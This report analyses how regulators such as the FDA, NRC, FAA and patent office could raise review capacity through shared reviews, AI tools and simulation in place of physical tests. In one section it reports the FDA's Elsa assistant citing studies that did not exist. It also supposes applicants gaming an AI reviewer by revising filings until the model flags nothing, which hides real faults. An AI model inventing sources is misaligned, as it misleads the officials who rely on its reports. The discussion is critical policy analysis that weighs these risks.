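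The United States and Britain agreed on a broader nuclear partnership in September 2025. Each country's regulator can use the other's assessment to support its own. The governments aim to finish design reviews within two years and site licensing within one, and the British government expected the time needed for a licence to fall from three or four years to about two. It is too early to know whether the regulators can meet these targets.

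### The limit on gains from pooling

Suppose n agencies must each review every product that companies want to sell in all n countries, and each agency can decide 100 applications a year. Then 100 products a year reach all n markets. With perfect sharing, each agency reviews a different 100 products and the others accept the results, so 100n products a year reach all n markets. Pooling can therefore raise joint capacity by a factor of at most n.

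In practice, each agency will want to check some of the others' work. If it repeats a share r of every review that another agency leads, the total work per product is 1 + (n − 1)r full reviews instead of n. Joint capacity then rises by a factor of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Pooling reviews cannot multiply capacity by more than 1/r, where r is the share of each review that every partner repeats, no matter how many agencies join. If each partner repeats a fifth of the review, even a worldwide pool multiplies capacity by less than five.

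If applications are growing at rate g and capacity doesn't otherwise grow, a gain by a factor of M lasts for ln(M)/g years:

| Agencies | Share of each review that partners repeat | Gain in capacity | Years until 26% growth uses it up | Years until 59% growth uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 2 times | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 20 percent | 1.7 times | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 9 | None | 9 times | 8.5 | 3.7 |
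| 9 | 20 percent | 3.5 times | 4.8 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 50 percent | 1.8 times | 2.3 | 1.0 |

The row with nine agencies and no repetition shows about the best that Orbis could do if the FDA and its eight partners were all the same size. Because they differ in size, the largest gains the least from pooling. If one agency has 1,000 reviewers and four others have 100 each, pooling all of them gives the large agency's market at most 40 percent more reviews, while each small country gets access to 14 times as many reviewers as it employs.

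Sharing reviews also saves less work when companies don't want to sell in every country. In Orbis's first year, companies filed 60 applications for 16 projects, or just under four per project, so sharing could have reduced the work by a factor of about four at most.

These gains are still worthwhile because several years of extra capacity would give an agency time to hire and train people, and agencies can start sharing reviews much sooner than a new reviewer can work alone. After those years, the approval rate can again grow only as fast as the pooled agencies can add reviewers or reduce the hours each review takes.

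### Shared mistakes and lost trust

Repeating a review has some value because a second agency may catch what the first one missed. If each reviewer misses a dangerous fault one time in ten, two independent reviews would both miss it one time in a hundred. A single shared review would miss it one time in ten and let the product into both markets. Real reviews are less independent, since both agencies read the same company's test results. A sensible compromise would be to share the routine parts of a review and repeat the few where an error would do the most harm.

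The 737 MAX shows how quickly one agency's mistake can undo the capacity gained by relying on its reviews. Foreign authorities had largely relied on the FAA's original certification. After the crashes, Europe's aviation regulator carried out its own review and let the aircraft return in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. It also said it would examine American designs more closely. If nine agencies lost confidence in one another and each began repeating 50 percent of the others' reviews instead of 20 percent, their joint capacity would fall by almost half.

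Different rules also limit how much review work agencies can share. A US finding that a reactor meets an American standard may not show that it meets British requirements, even if the underlying calculations are useful to a British inspector. Harmonising the rules would reduce the share of the review that each agency repeats, but a country may have good reasons for its own rules, such as different earthquake risks or medical practice.

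Liability is less clear when a private certifier or foreign regulator does the review. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse sold breast implants filled with industrial silicone while the German certifier TÜV Rheinland approved its quality system. A French appeal court held the certifier negligent in 2021. The risk of such claims may make private certifiers more careful, but it could also make them slow or unwilling to take on unfamiliar devices. If a public regulator relies on a foreign decision, voters will still hold it responsible for harm from a product it barely examined. This may be why most of these arrangements leave the final decision with each country.

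Agencies that rely on one lead reviewer are also delayed by its backlog. If the FDA falls behind on a cancer drug, a partner waiting for the FDA's assessment must wait longer, even if the partner's own staff have time to spare. The pool avoids this only if several members can lead reviews, so small agencies would have to keep enough experts to do full assessments even in years when they mostly use other agencies' work.

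## Can AI tools raise the number of reviews an agency completes?

AI tools have made some review tasks much faster, but the FDA, the NRC and the US patent office do not appear to have published any figures showing that AI lets them complete more reviews. When applications are growing quickly, even a large one-time cut in review time would help a regulator keep up for only a few more years. To keep up for longer, an agency would have to keep reducing the hours people spend on each application, and would eventually leave almost the whole review to AI.

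### What partial automation can achieve

Suppose AI makes a share p of the staff hours in a review s times faster. That part now takes p/s of the original total, while the rest still takes 1 − p. With the same staff, the number of completed reviews rises by a factor of

overall speed-up = 1/((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 60 percent of the review work ten times faster, the agency can complete about 2.2 times as many reviews. If applications grow at a continuous 40 percent a year, they use up that gain in ln(2.2)/0.4, or about two years. If AI did the same 60 percent instantly, the gain would last only about four months longer.

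| Share of work automated (p) | How much faster (s) | Overall speed-up | Years until 40% growth uses it up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10 times | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| 60% | 10 times | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| 60% | takes no time | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 90% | 10 times | 5.3 | 4.2 |
| 99% | 100 times | 50 | 9.8 |

Checking the AI's work also takes staff time. If AI does that 60 percent in a tenth of the time it used to take, but a reviewer then spends 30 percent of that original time checking the output, s is only 2.5 and the overall speed-up falls from 2.2 to 1.6.

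To keep up with 40 percent growth without hiring, an agency would have to cut staff hours per application by a third every year. In the earlier examples, each case takes two reviewer-years, or about 3,600 hours. That would have to fall to 66 hours after ten years and to just over one hour after twenty.

### Which tasks AI does now

| Task | Use of AI by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Checking that an application is complete | The NRC planned a tool for 2026 |
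| Searching past documents | In use at the FDA and NRC, and in a pilot at the patent office |
| Summarising and drafting | In use at the FDA and NRC |
| Recalculating the applicant's results | Plans to combine AI with simulation |
| Asking the applicant questions | Researchers have demonstrated it in a mock review |
| Judging the evidence and signing the decision | Officials still do this |

An NRC presentation lists the completeness tool among the agency's 2026 activities, along with trials of AI agents, which carry out several steps of a task on their own. For recalculation, *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (Axios, 2025) reports that a national laboratory and the AI company Atomic Canyon planned to combine detailed simulations with AI that automates parts of the review. The plan had only been announced and had no results yet.

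Patent examiners spend much of their time searching for documents on similar earlier inventions. *Overcoming the Regulatory Bottleneck via Agent-to-Agent Protocols* (Dave, Grabaskas and colleagues, 2026) describes a USPTO pilot, begun in October 2025, in which AI lists up to ten such documents before an examiner sees the application. This could save search time, and an applicant who sees a close match early might narrow the claim or abandon the application. The office's backlog fell between January 2025 and April 2026, but the pilot ran for less than half of that period, and the backlog totals don't separate its effect from other changes.

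### The FDA's Elsa

In June 2025, the FDA gave all its centres Elsa, an assistant based on a large language model. The FDA said at launch that employees were already using it to speed up reviews of clinical-trial plans and scientific evaluations. A month earlier, an official in the drug centre said an AI tool had done a task in minutes that used to take three days, according to Law360, a legal news service. If that task came up once in a review that takes 450 working days, the agency's capacity would rise by less than 1 percent. The gain would be much larger if reviewers did such tasks every week.

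That month, officials said Elsa could not hallucinate (invent facts or sources) when staff used it on document libraries, RAPS reported. By July 2025, anonymous FDA sources had complained that it cited studies that didn't exist, and the commissioner, Marty Makary, had acknowledged the problem, according to PharmExec's *Can AI Accelerate Clinical Review at FDA?* (2025). Both accounts could be accurate if Elsa invented the studies when staff weren't using it on those libraries. BioSpace's *FDA’s AI Rollout Raises Questions Around Readiness, Legality* reports that it was unclear whether the FDA had an effective way to measure Elsa's accuracy, and the agency doesn't appear to have published an error rate since.

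The tool has changed a lot since then. In December 2025 the FDA announced plans to use AI agents in pre-market reviews and inspections. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, Elsa 4.0, released in May 2026, works directly on the agency's consolidated data, so reviewers no longer have to give it documents. The number of AI uses the FDA reported rose 148 percent between 2024 and 2025 (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*), but that figure counts kinds of use, not completed reviews. The chief AI officer, the acting chief information officer and Makary have all left, and Bilodeau says it is unclear who now leads the work.

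The drug centre lost 18 percent of its staff in fiscal 2025. By the formula, AI that made a fifth of the work done by the remaining employees ten times faster would exactly offset that loss. AI may have made up for some of the missing reviewers, which could be one reason approval times have not visibly lengthened so far. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs in November 2026 and that the shortage was affecting drug companies. Any time Elsa has saved has not been enough to end the shortage.

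### Faster reactor reviews, with or without AI

The NRC has moved more cautiously. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) describes the agency's main tool, SimplifAI, a chatbot launched in August 2025 that answers staff questions from the agency's own documents. In January 2026, the NRC's *How We Are Using AI* listed four uses, but only SimplifAI and Microsoft's Copilot assistant were in operation. FedScoop reports that each entry covers many smaller uses, most of them still pilots.

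In June 2026 the NRC's chief data officer, Basia Sall, said that AI was shortening licensing reviews, by months according to the headline of Graham (2026), in *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*. The NRC has published planned and actual review times that help put this in context:

| Review | Planned months | Actual months | Staff resources below estimate | Extra reviews the same staff could do |
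|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kairos Hermes | 21 | 18 | 6% | 6% |
| Kairos Hermes 2 | 14 | 10 | 43% | 75% |
| NuScale, 77-megawatt module | 24 | 22 | 8% | 9% |
| TerraPower Kemmerer | 27 | 18 | 11% | 12% |

The last column is calculated from the one before it. The first three reviews ended before SimplifAI existed, so the NRC could beat its schedules without it. The Kemmerer review ended four months after SimplifAI's launch and took a third less time than planned, but used only 11 percent less staff time. The delay (τ) therefore improved much more than capacity (μ) did.

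AI's share of even that gain is unknown. The NRC slide deck *Efficiency in Action* lists AI alongside better scheduling, performance monitoring and a graded approach to reviews. Dave and colleagues report that the NRC had already cut staff hours on licensing work for operating reactors by 35 percent without AI. That is enough to raise capacity by about half.

Agencies may also use the saved hours for work other than reviews. In its *FY26 AI Strategic Plan*, the NRC hopes that automating document review will free staff for oversight, inspection and research. Governments can instead use the savings to cut staff. At a May hearing of the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee (2026), a senator expected the NRC to handle more licensing work, faster and with fewer staff, because of efficiencies it had been told to make. If AI doubles output per reviewer and the agency halves the number of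 reviewers, its review capacity does not change.

### Tests of AI drafting at the energy laboratories

US energy laboratories have published more detailed tests than the regulators, but mainly of tools that help applicants write. In a demonstration for the Department of Energy, Everstar's AI tool wrote a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application in about a day. A team would typically take four to six weeks, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). An expert who read the chapter compared it to a "Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. The demonstration did not test how long the NRC would need to review such a chapter.

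Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, tested a Microsoft drafting tool on one chapter of a safety report for a hypothetical reactor at Idaho National Laboratory. They also gave one section to two general chatbots and scored all three results from 1 to 5:

| | Microsoft tool (GPT-4o) | ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | Claude (Sonnet 4.6) |
|---|---|---|---|
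| Factual correctness | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Technical detail | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Completeness | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| Traceable sources | 3 | 2 | 5 |

The design documents limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres per second. The Microsoft tool gave the limit as 10,500, a figure no source supported. Both chatbots gave the correct figure. Some search settings also made the Microsoft tool repeat itself or leave out whole structures. This was a small test of a single section, but it shows how large the difference between model generations can be. The Microsoft tool used a model from May 2024 because newer ones were not yet approved for the laboratory's secure government cloud. An agency in the same position would review applications with much weaker AI than the applicants used to write them.

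Experts who reviewed the chapter expected the tool to halve the effort of writing it, though nobody timed a full comparison. NRIC, the reactor innovation centre that sponsored the test, suggested in a separate methodology paper, *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026), that the wider approach could also cut regulatory review cycles by as much as 50 percent. The test didn't involve a regulator's review, so it provides no evidence for that second figure.

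### A projection for reactor reviews

Dave and colleagues at the Argonne and Idaho national laboratories modelled how AI could help with the questions the NRC sends to applicants. NuScale's first design review generated more than 4,000 of them. Each round typically takes 60 to 90 days, because even simple questions pass through several managers. In the proposed system, the NRC's AI agent would send simple questions straight to the applicant's agent, and a shared log would record every message. In a mock review with the researchers' own agents on both sides, two rounds of questions took under two minutes.

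Their model compares this direct exchange with a more modest change in which each organisation uses AI separately and people still pass the messages. If the regulator saved the same share of labour as the two sides together, capacity for this part of the review would rise as follows:

| Assumptions about AI | Separate tools: labour cost saved | Capacity | Direct exchange: labour cost saved | Capacity |
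|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 17% | 1.2 times | 50% | 2.0 times |
| Moderate | 28% | 1.4 times | 68% | 3.1 times |
| Optimistic | 38% | 1.6 times | 77% | 4.3 times |

These savings are projections based on automation rates that the researchers chose themselves, guided by studies of consulting, programming and other office work. Their starting cost of $89 million for handling the questions is less than a fifth of the $500 million that NuScale spent on its application, so the model leaves out a lot of work.

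The projected review time falls from 42 months to about 15. The result is the same under all three sets of assumptions because experts still have to check the AI's drafts, and faster drafting doesn't shorten that queue. One design produces about 2,280 complex questions, and experts would need 182 days to check the drafts for them at the model's assumed rate of 12.5 a day. These figures imply that the NRC could complete only about two such reviews a year, however fast the AI wrote. Completing more would require more experts or less checking.

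### What does a signature require?

US federal policy requires human oversight of AI whose output is a main basis for decisions with significant legal or safety effects, as Dave and colleagues explain. Agencies must also keep a record of their reasons that courts and hearing boards can examine. Signing a decision takes seconds, so it barely limits capacity. The official's time goes to reading and understanding the material first, and a rule that a named person must sign doesn't specify how much they must read and understand.

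Under the Dave proposal, AI would have to link every technical claim in a binding document to a source, and a person would write any claim the AI couldn't link. This should catch most invented citations. It would be less effective when a real source doesn't support the claim, because a reviewer can detect that only by reading the source. Permanent records don't help with this either, since, as the paper notes, a hallucination that someone signs becomes permanent too.

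Reviewers may also check less carefully as they come to trust a tool. Suppose AI makes a serious error in one summary in 100, and careful reviewers catch nine out of ten of these errors, so one summary in 1,000 misleads the agency. A better model halves the error rate to one in 200, but reviewers relax and catch only half of the errors. One summary in 400 now misleads the agency, which is more than before. Tight review deadlines would make careless checking more likely.

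Confidentiality is a more practical problem. Applications contain trade secrets, and reactor files can include security information. The NRC tested outside models only on public data, and the FDA says that Elsa's models do not train on data from companies. These precautions are reasonable, but performance on public documents may be a poor guide to performance on real applications, and the models can't learn from many of the most relevant past cases.

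### When applicants use AI too

Long applications used to be expensive to write, so companies had a reason to keep them short. If AI can produce 208 pages in a day, an applicant may include every analysis that might prevent a question. If longer applications doubled the work in every task, the speed-up of 2.2 in the first example would fall to 1.1. Agencies may also receive more applications, just as computer science conferences have received more papers. An agency could set page limits or require data in a standard format, which would help its AI as much as its staff.

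A model that reviews applications might also rate text more highly when it resembles the model's own output. Applicants could then gain an advantage by having the same model write their applications, and a small company with a good product and a plainly written application could lose out. Agencies could test for this fairly cheaply by giving the model two versions of the same evidence, one written by engineers and one rewritten by AI, and comparing the results.

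Deliberate gaming would be harder to detect. A company with access to a similar model could revise its application hundreds of times until the model flagged no problems. Some revisions would fix real problems, but others would hide them better. This is harder to do with a human reviewer, because the company can't run a copy of that person.

### Should people still review applications?

The best case for near-complete automation is that people are slow and expensive and make serious mistakes themselves. Human reviewers missed the danger in the 737 MAX. In the Dave model, a novel question takes 240 hours of labour at $250 an hour, or $60,000, while the computing cost is $400. For $60,000, an agency could have AI examine the question 150 times, with different models looking for different faults. The agency could also use AI to recheck every approved product whenever new evidence appeared, which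 no agency has the staff to do now.

Human reviewers may also be too cautious. Chaudhri, Korth and colleagues point out in *Unsnarling the Red Tape* (2026) that agencies are often punished more for approving something harmful than for delaying something useful. An AI that applied a stated standard consistently could approve good products that a nervous official would hold back. But the same incentive will make agencies reluctant to remove the human check, because an official who relied on AI would be blamed for its first fatal mistake.

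One argument for human judgement is that the application file can't answer every question in a review. Dave and colleagues describe NuScale and the NRC spending time debating which accidents were "credible" enough to need protection, because the rules didn't define the word. Choosing a definition means deciding how much risk the public should bear. AI can lay out the consequences of each definition, but there is a good democratic reason for an accountable official to choose. Chaudhri and colleagues likewise want software to support legal interpretation and institutional judgement without replacing them. This argument supports having people set the standards and decide new kinds of case, but it is a much weaker reason to have them read every page of the fiftieth similar application.

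The stronger argument for keeping people in ordinary reviews is that AI reviewers could all miss the same fault. Running a model 150 times helps little if it makes the same mistake every time, and different models may share that mistake because they may have learned from much of the same text. An agency could then miss the fault in every application that has it, whereas human reviewers are more likely to make different mistakes.

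### What evidence would settle it?

Agencies could plant faults in copies of real applications, such as a wrong leak rate, a missing test or a dangerous system described as unimportant. They could compare how many faults people find alone, how many AI finds alone, and how many the two find together. If the AI found all of 300 planted faults, the agency could be about 95 percent confident that the AI misses fewer than 1 percent of faults of that kind. Measuring this from real accidents would take far longer, because they are rare.

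Planted faults resemble problems that someone has already thought of, so a useful second test would use past applications whose defects were discovered only after approval. The agency would have to choose cases that were not public, because a model may have learned from its training data what went wrong with a product like the 737 MAX. To measure capacity, the agency could randomly assign similar applications to teams with and without AI, then count staff hours per final decision, including time spent on cases that came back for further review.

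If reviewers working with AI caught no more faults than AI alone, their checks would add delay but no safety, and the agency could start removing them for familiar designs. If people kept finding faults that AI missed, the effect on capacity would depend on where they found them. In the Dave model, novel questions make up 7 percent of questions but take 19 percent of the labour. If people kept all of that work and AI handled the rest unchecked, the agency could handle about 5.3 times as many questions, and applications growing at 40 percent a year would use up the gain in about four years.

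## Can analysis and simulation replace physical tests?

Simulation can already replace some tests when a design closely resembles one that engineers have tested. It is least reliable for the unusual designs that AI might produce, because there are few measurements to check it against. Some tests take years no matter how good the software is. Regulators can shorten the approval delay by allowing limited use of a product while the slowest tests continue.

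### Test time and test equipment

A physical test shows how the real product behaves, including effects that nobody thought to put in a model. In a full-scale fatigue test, a rig repeatedly bends and pressurises an airframe to imitate years of flying. Suppose the rig imitates 100 flights a day and the airframe has to survive 120,000 flights, twice its planned working life. Each test then takes 3.3 years, a fixed delay that adding rigs would not shorten. If the industry has only ten rigs, it also faces a capacity limit of about three completed tests a year.

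The time needed for flight testing depends more on the amount of equipment. Button, a journalist who interviewed engineers for the magazine *Aerospace America* in about 2022, reports that manufacturers typically need 12 to 18 months to fly all the required manoeuvres. The original Boeing 787 needed 4,645 hours of test flights, according to Siemens, which sells simulation software. If each test aircraft flew 40 hours a month, six aircraft would need about 19 months to fly those hours, and twelve would need about ten.

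Sometimes no available facility can run the required test. Boeing wanted to check how a 777 fuselage would withstand hitting the ground at 30 feet per second, but its test facility was only tall enough for 22, according to Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE*. Boeing showed that its simulation matched the slower impact. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so the simulation then had to predict a crash with 86 percent more energy than the one Boeing had measured. Relying on it is reasonable only if the fuselage doesn't start to fail in new ways between the two speeds.

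Flight tests can also kill people. In April 2011, a Gulfstream G650 business jet stalled and crashed during a take-off test with one engine at idle, killing all four people on board. US accident investigators concluded that a simulation could have shown beforehand that the aircraft could not take off safely at the target speed.

### How a computer model replaces a crash test

Aircraft seats show how certification by analysis works, because the FAA has written down in detail what it will accept. A new type of seat must pass crash tests with a dummy, or its maker must supply "rational analysis based on dynamic tests of a similar type seat", according to the FAA's *Use of Dynamic Analysis Methods for Seat Certification* (2012). The FAA's *Methodology for Dynamic Seat Certification by Analysis* (2018) describes the analysis, which has six main steps:

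1. The company defines what it will use the model for and agrees the pass marks with the FAA.
2. It checks that the software solves its equations correctly, for example by dividing the seat into smaller and smaller elements until the answer stops changing.
3. It simulates a crash test that has already taken place and compares the two. Peak loads should normally agree within 10 percent.
4. It allows for uncertainty in the test and the model.
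5. It uses the model only for seats and crashes similar to those in the tests.
6. It submits a report, and the FAA decides whether to accept the result.

The first step determines how good the model has to be. A company may use the model to find the worst-case seat arrangement and then crash-test that one, or to skip the crash test for a modified version of a certified seat. A model error is more dangerous in the second case because no test follows. The engineering standard ASME V&V 40, which the FDA drew on for its 2023 guidance on simulation, contains a general version of this principle for medical devices. The evidence for a model must be stronger the more a decision depends on it and the more harm a wrong decision could do.

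In the third step, the company is not allowed to simply adjust the model until its results match the test. The FAA calls that calibration and says it gives no confidence that the model can predict anything untested. The FAA also rejects any model whose only validation is agreement with another validated model.

The limit on the load in the dummy's spine shows how the fourth step works. The legal maximum is 1,500 pounds, but repeated tests of the same cushion vary by about 125 pounds either way. The FAA converts this spread into a standard deviation of 42 pounds. For 95 percent confidence that the true load is within the limit, the predicted load should be at least 1.645 standard deviations below it:

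1,500 − 1.645 × 42 ≈ 1,430 pounds

If the model's prediction was 50 pounds too low in the validation test, the maximum allowed prediction for one of the two standard dummies falls to 1,380 pounds. A less accurate model therefore restricts the designer more.

A validated model applies only to a fairly narrow range of cases. A test of a four-legged seat cannot validate a model of a three-legged one, and a model that has only matched forward crashes cannot predict vertical ones. If nothing broke in the validation tests, there is little reason to trust the model's predictions of when something will break. Even a new software version or a different computer requires validating the model again.

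European guidance addresses many of the same topics. A memorandum on structural models proposed by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), also covers the analysts' experience and record-keeping. For helicopters, *Preliminary Guidelines for the Rotorcraft Certification by Simulation Process* (2023) covers how much the simulation influences the decision, as well as how predictable and credible it is.

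### What seat makers save

The maker still has to crash-test the first seat in each family. Significant changes to how the seat attaches to the floor need a new series of tests, and any change that makes the dummy's head hit something much faster probably does too. For most other structural changes, a validated model can replace the test.

This method reduces the number of tests but doesn't always save time. *Los Angeles ACO Experience* (Farina, 2012), a presentation from an FAA certification office, reports that two seat companies had recently tried it. Both mostly made variants of existing seats and could deliver a new one in as little as three months, so a computer model that took longer than that to build and get accepted would have delayed them.

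The FAA also took a long time to accept analysis in place of crash tests. When it proposed crash tests for small aircraft seats in 1986, it said there was not enough data to allow analysis instead, but it worded the rule so that analysis could be allowed later. Its first guidance on such analysis came out in 2003. AI could write a better crash model in far less than 16 years, but the FAA would still need crash tests to compare it with.

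### How many flight tests could simulation replace?

Rob Gregg, Boeing's chief aerodynamicist for commercial aircraft, told Button that analysis could eventually replace half of the flight-test conditions. If that halved the flying hours for an aircraft like the 787, six test aircraft could finish in about 10 months instead of 19. At the time, though, the FAA accepted analysis mainly for minor changes, such as adding an antenna it had already certified on a related model.

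More recently, the German aerospace centre DLR compared a virtual assessment of Airbus A320 flaps with existing test results, according to Aviation Week's *DLR Sees Certification By Analysis Helping To Mature Technology Sooner* (2026). DLR's Markus Fischer said it had worked, but it didn't replace any tests because the flaps had already been tested. Fischer expects companies to do more testing at first to gain regulators' trust, so certification by analysis could briefly increase demand for test facilities before reducing it.

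The hardest flights to simulate are those close to a stall, when air stops flowing smoothly over the wing. Standard aerodynamic software averages out the turbulence and predicts cruise flight well. Large-eddy simulation, a more accurate method, calculates the larger swirls directly, and its estimate of the wing's maximum lift can differ from the standard software's by 10 to 15 percent. Stall speed varies with the inverse square root of maximum lift, so this difference changes the calculated stall speed by 5 to 7 percent. Take-off speeds and runway lengths depend on stall speed, and the G650 crashed when its wing stalled earlier than its crew expected.

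Juan Alonso of Stanford University, who co-wrote NASA's *A guide for aircraft certification by analysis* (Mauery 2021), told Button that the size of the model's error was often unknown and that methods for estimating it were not ready for use. He wants simulations to show that an aircraft will meet a safety threshold at least 99.9999 percent of the time. Physical tests cannot show that directly either, because it would take about three million tests without a failure. Instead, the rules add a margin, so a wing that should never experience more than 2.5 times the force of gravity must survive 3.75 times on the test rig. Alonso also says that a simulation only has to be as good as the flight test it replaces. That standard is much easier to meet and seems fairer.

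In *Development Strategies for Uncertainty Quantification to Enable Aircraft Certification by Analysis* (2024), Schaefer, Brekemeyer and colleagues from Boeing, Airbus, NASA and DLR expected wider use of certification by analysis between 2040 and 2050. They listed four kinds of obstacle: attitudes, software tools, benchmark data and established processes. AI could improve the tools much sooner, but benchmark data have to come from experiments.

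Replacing tests with analysis may also move the bottleneck from test rigs to reviewers. Willem Doeland, an EASA specialist, told Button that the agency didn't have the knowledge to judge every software tool or the resources to acquire it, and wanted software developers to set their own quality standards. If checking a simulation takes a reviewer longer than reading a test report, a regulator with too few specialists could approve fewer designs.

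### Simulations that learn from other simulations

Large-eddy simulation has become much more practical. Around 2022, Alonso said simulating a whole airliner in an extreme manoeuvre would take between 10,000 and 100,000 processor cores. *HiLiftAeroML* (Ashton, Clark and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,800 large-eddy simulations of a NASA airliner model in landing and take-off configurations, each typically run on eight graphics-processor machines. The simulations covered 180 combinations of flap and slat settings, each at ten angles of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air).

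They then trained two AI models, GeoTransolver and Transolver, to predict the results without running the simulation. The errors in predicted surface pressure depended heavily on how the test cases differed from the training cases:

| Difference from training | GeoTransolver error | Transolver error |
|---|---|---|
| Same range of settings and angles | 4.5% | 5.2% |
| Flap and slat combinations not in training | 4.8% | 5.9% |
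| Larger flap and slat deflections than in training | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Higher angles of attack than in training | 49% | 66% |
| Same range, but 35 training cases instead of 1,260 | 42% | 39% |

At the higher angles, where the air separates from the wing, both models predicted lift less accurately than using the average for every case. They worked well on unfamiliar shapes when the airflow was familiar. A strange-looking AI-designed wing in a familiar flow might therefore be easier to certify by analysis than an ordinary wing in an unfamiliar one. But all 180 shapes were variants of one aircraft, so the results are little evidence of how the models would perform on a completely different layout.

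These errors measure how far the AI's predictions were from the simulation results, not from the behavior of a real aircraft. The simulations agreed reasonably well with a wind-tunnel test of one landing configuration, which had measurements at three angles. Under a rule like the FAA's for seats, a manufacturer would have to compare the AI's predictions directly with physical tests.

A safer use of machine learning is to improve one part of a physics-based simulation, as Alonso recommends. *General-purpose Data-driven Wall Model for Low-speed Flows Part I* (2025) describes a learned model of the thin layer of air next to the aircraft's skin. When the researchers tried it on the same kind of NASA aircraft, they concluded that most of the remaining error probably came from outside the learned part. Improving one component with AI does not help much if another component limits accuracy.

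### New designs have the least evidence behind them

The FAA already accepts a great deal of calculation for aircraft structures, because testing every load would be impractical. The amount of new testing depends on how much the structure resembles an earlier one, according to the FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014):

| Structure | Resemblance to tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different layout or materials | Analysis and new strength tests |
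| Similar new | Comparable layout and materials | Analysis, old tests and a few new ones |
| Derivative | Nearly identical | Analysis and old tests |

If a heavier version of an aircraft has thicker parts but the same layout and materials, the old tests may be enough. Changing the spacing of the wing's ribs may require new tests.

Suppose ten rigs each take 3.3 years per test, so together they complete about three tests a year. If one design in ten is new enough to need a test, the rigs can support about 30 designs a year. If AI raises that share to half, they can support only about six. A large number of small improvements would therefore use much less test capacity than a smaller number of radical designs.

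AI search also tends to pick designs that the simulation overrates. Suppose an AI compares 1,000 equally good designs using a simulation with independent random errors that have a standard deviation of 5 percent. The top-rated design will look about 16 percent better than it is, because the AI picked the one with the largest error in its favor. The real effect could be smaller because similar designs share some of their errors, but it grows as the search covers more designs. Physical tests therefore matter most for the design that the simulation rates highest.

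AI could make good use of scarce physical tests by looking for designs within the range that old tests cover, or by choosing the test that would validate the simulation model for the most later designs. Companies would have to share their test results to get the full benefit. A manufacturer with decades of private test data can certify a derivative of an existing design by analysis, while a new competitor may have to test a similar structure from the beginning.

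### One fuel test for several reactors

US reactor licensing rules let a company rely on analysis of its safety features, but unless the company tests a prototype, they also require enough data to check the computer programs used in the analysis. Fuel data is among the slowest to collect, because neutrons and fission products damage fuel gradually and engineers cannot see the result until the fuel has spent a long time in a reactor.

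TRISO fuel consists of uranium grains about the size of poppy seeds, each coated in layers of carbon and silicon carbide that hold in the radioactive products. The Department of Energy began its current programme to qualify the fuel in 2002. Its first main test kept about 300,000 particles in a research reactor in Idaho from late 2006 to late 2009, and none failed. Researchers then heated samples to the temperatures expected in an accident and higher. In 2020 the NRC accepted a report on the first two irradiation tests. Any reactor developer can cite that report, provided its fuel stays within the tested limits.

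That took 18 years, but developers do not each have to repeat it. Kairos cools its reactor with molten salt and X-energy with helium, but both use TRISO fuel. Both companies still have to show that their own manufacturing produces particles as good as the tested ones, and that their reactors will not make the fuel hotter or use it for longer than the tests did. Simulation can help with the second task by calculating the conditions in a new reactor and comparing them with those in the test.

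Test data can stay useful for decades. TerraPower's fuel design relies partly on results from two government test reactors that stopped running in the early 1990s. But a company whose design goes beyond the old data may have nowhere to get more. Norway's Halden reactor, which tested fuel for many countries, closed in 2018, and a new research reactor needs its own design, money and permission to operate.

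### Times that resist compression

If a part T of the approval delay cannot be shortened and AI makes the remaining R years s times faster, then

approval delay = T + R/s

If 1.5 years of a five-year delay cannot be shortened, making the rest ten times faster reduces the total to 1.85 years. Making the rest a hundred times faster instead saves less than four more months.

Test delays slow design improvement more when each design has to wait for the last one's results. If every new fuel is 30 percent better and depends on a three-year irradiation of the previous one, fuels can improve by at most about 9.1 percent a year, even if AI does the design work instantly. Testing many variants in the same irradiation and keeping the best could make each improvement larger.

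Accelerated tests shorten some of these times. The fatigue rig in the first example imitates 100 flights a day, while an airliner might make four, so it fatigues the metal 25 times as fast. It does this by skipping the time between stresses, and so leaves out most of the corrosion that would happen then. For chemical ageing, engineers often assume that a reaction runs twice as fast for every 10 °C rise in temperature. By that rule, a material kept 30 °C hotter than normal ages eight times as fast, and five years of ageing take 7.5 months. The rule fails if the heat softens the material or starts a reaction that would never happen in normal use.

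Reactor operators speed up radiation damage in a similar way. They place samples of the vessel's steel between the core and the vessel wall, where more neutrons hit the samples than hit the wall. If the samples receive neutrons at three times the wall's rate, their condition after ten years is roughly what the wall's will be after 30. The operator can therefore start the reactor without decades of data and still get a warning long before the wall becomes too brittle. But raising the dose rate too far can change how the damage develops, and testing fuel at much higher power also makes the fuel hotter.

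Conditional approval instead lets the test continue after sales begin. US rules allow the FAA to certify an airliner before its fatigue test is complete if there is an approved plan to finish it. Until the test is finished, no aircraft may make more than half as many flights as the test has imitated. After a year, the rig in the example has imitated 36,500 flights, which allows each aircraft 18,250. Even an aircraft that entered service when the test began would have made only about 1,460. The 3.3-year test therefore adds almost nothing to the approval delay, but it still occupies a rig for that whole time, so conditional approval does not remove the limit on how many designs can be tested at once.

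Aircraft can enter service before fatigue testing ends because the test rig stays far ahead of them in simulated flights, and cracks in the test airframe give a warning in time. Starting service before testing ends is harder to justify when the first failure could be catastrophic. For new reactor fuels, power companies often start with a few test assemblies among many ordinary ones, which limits the harm if the new fuel performs badly.

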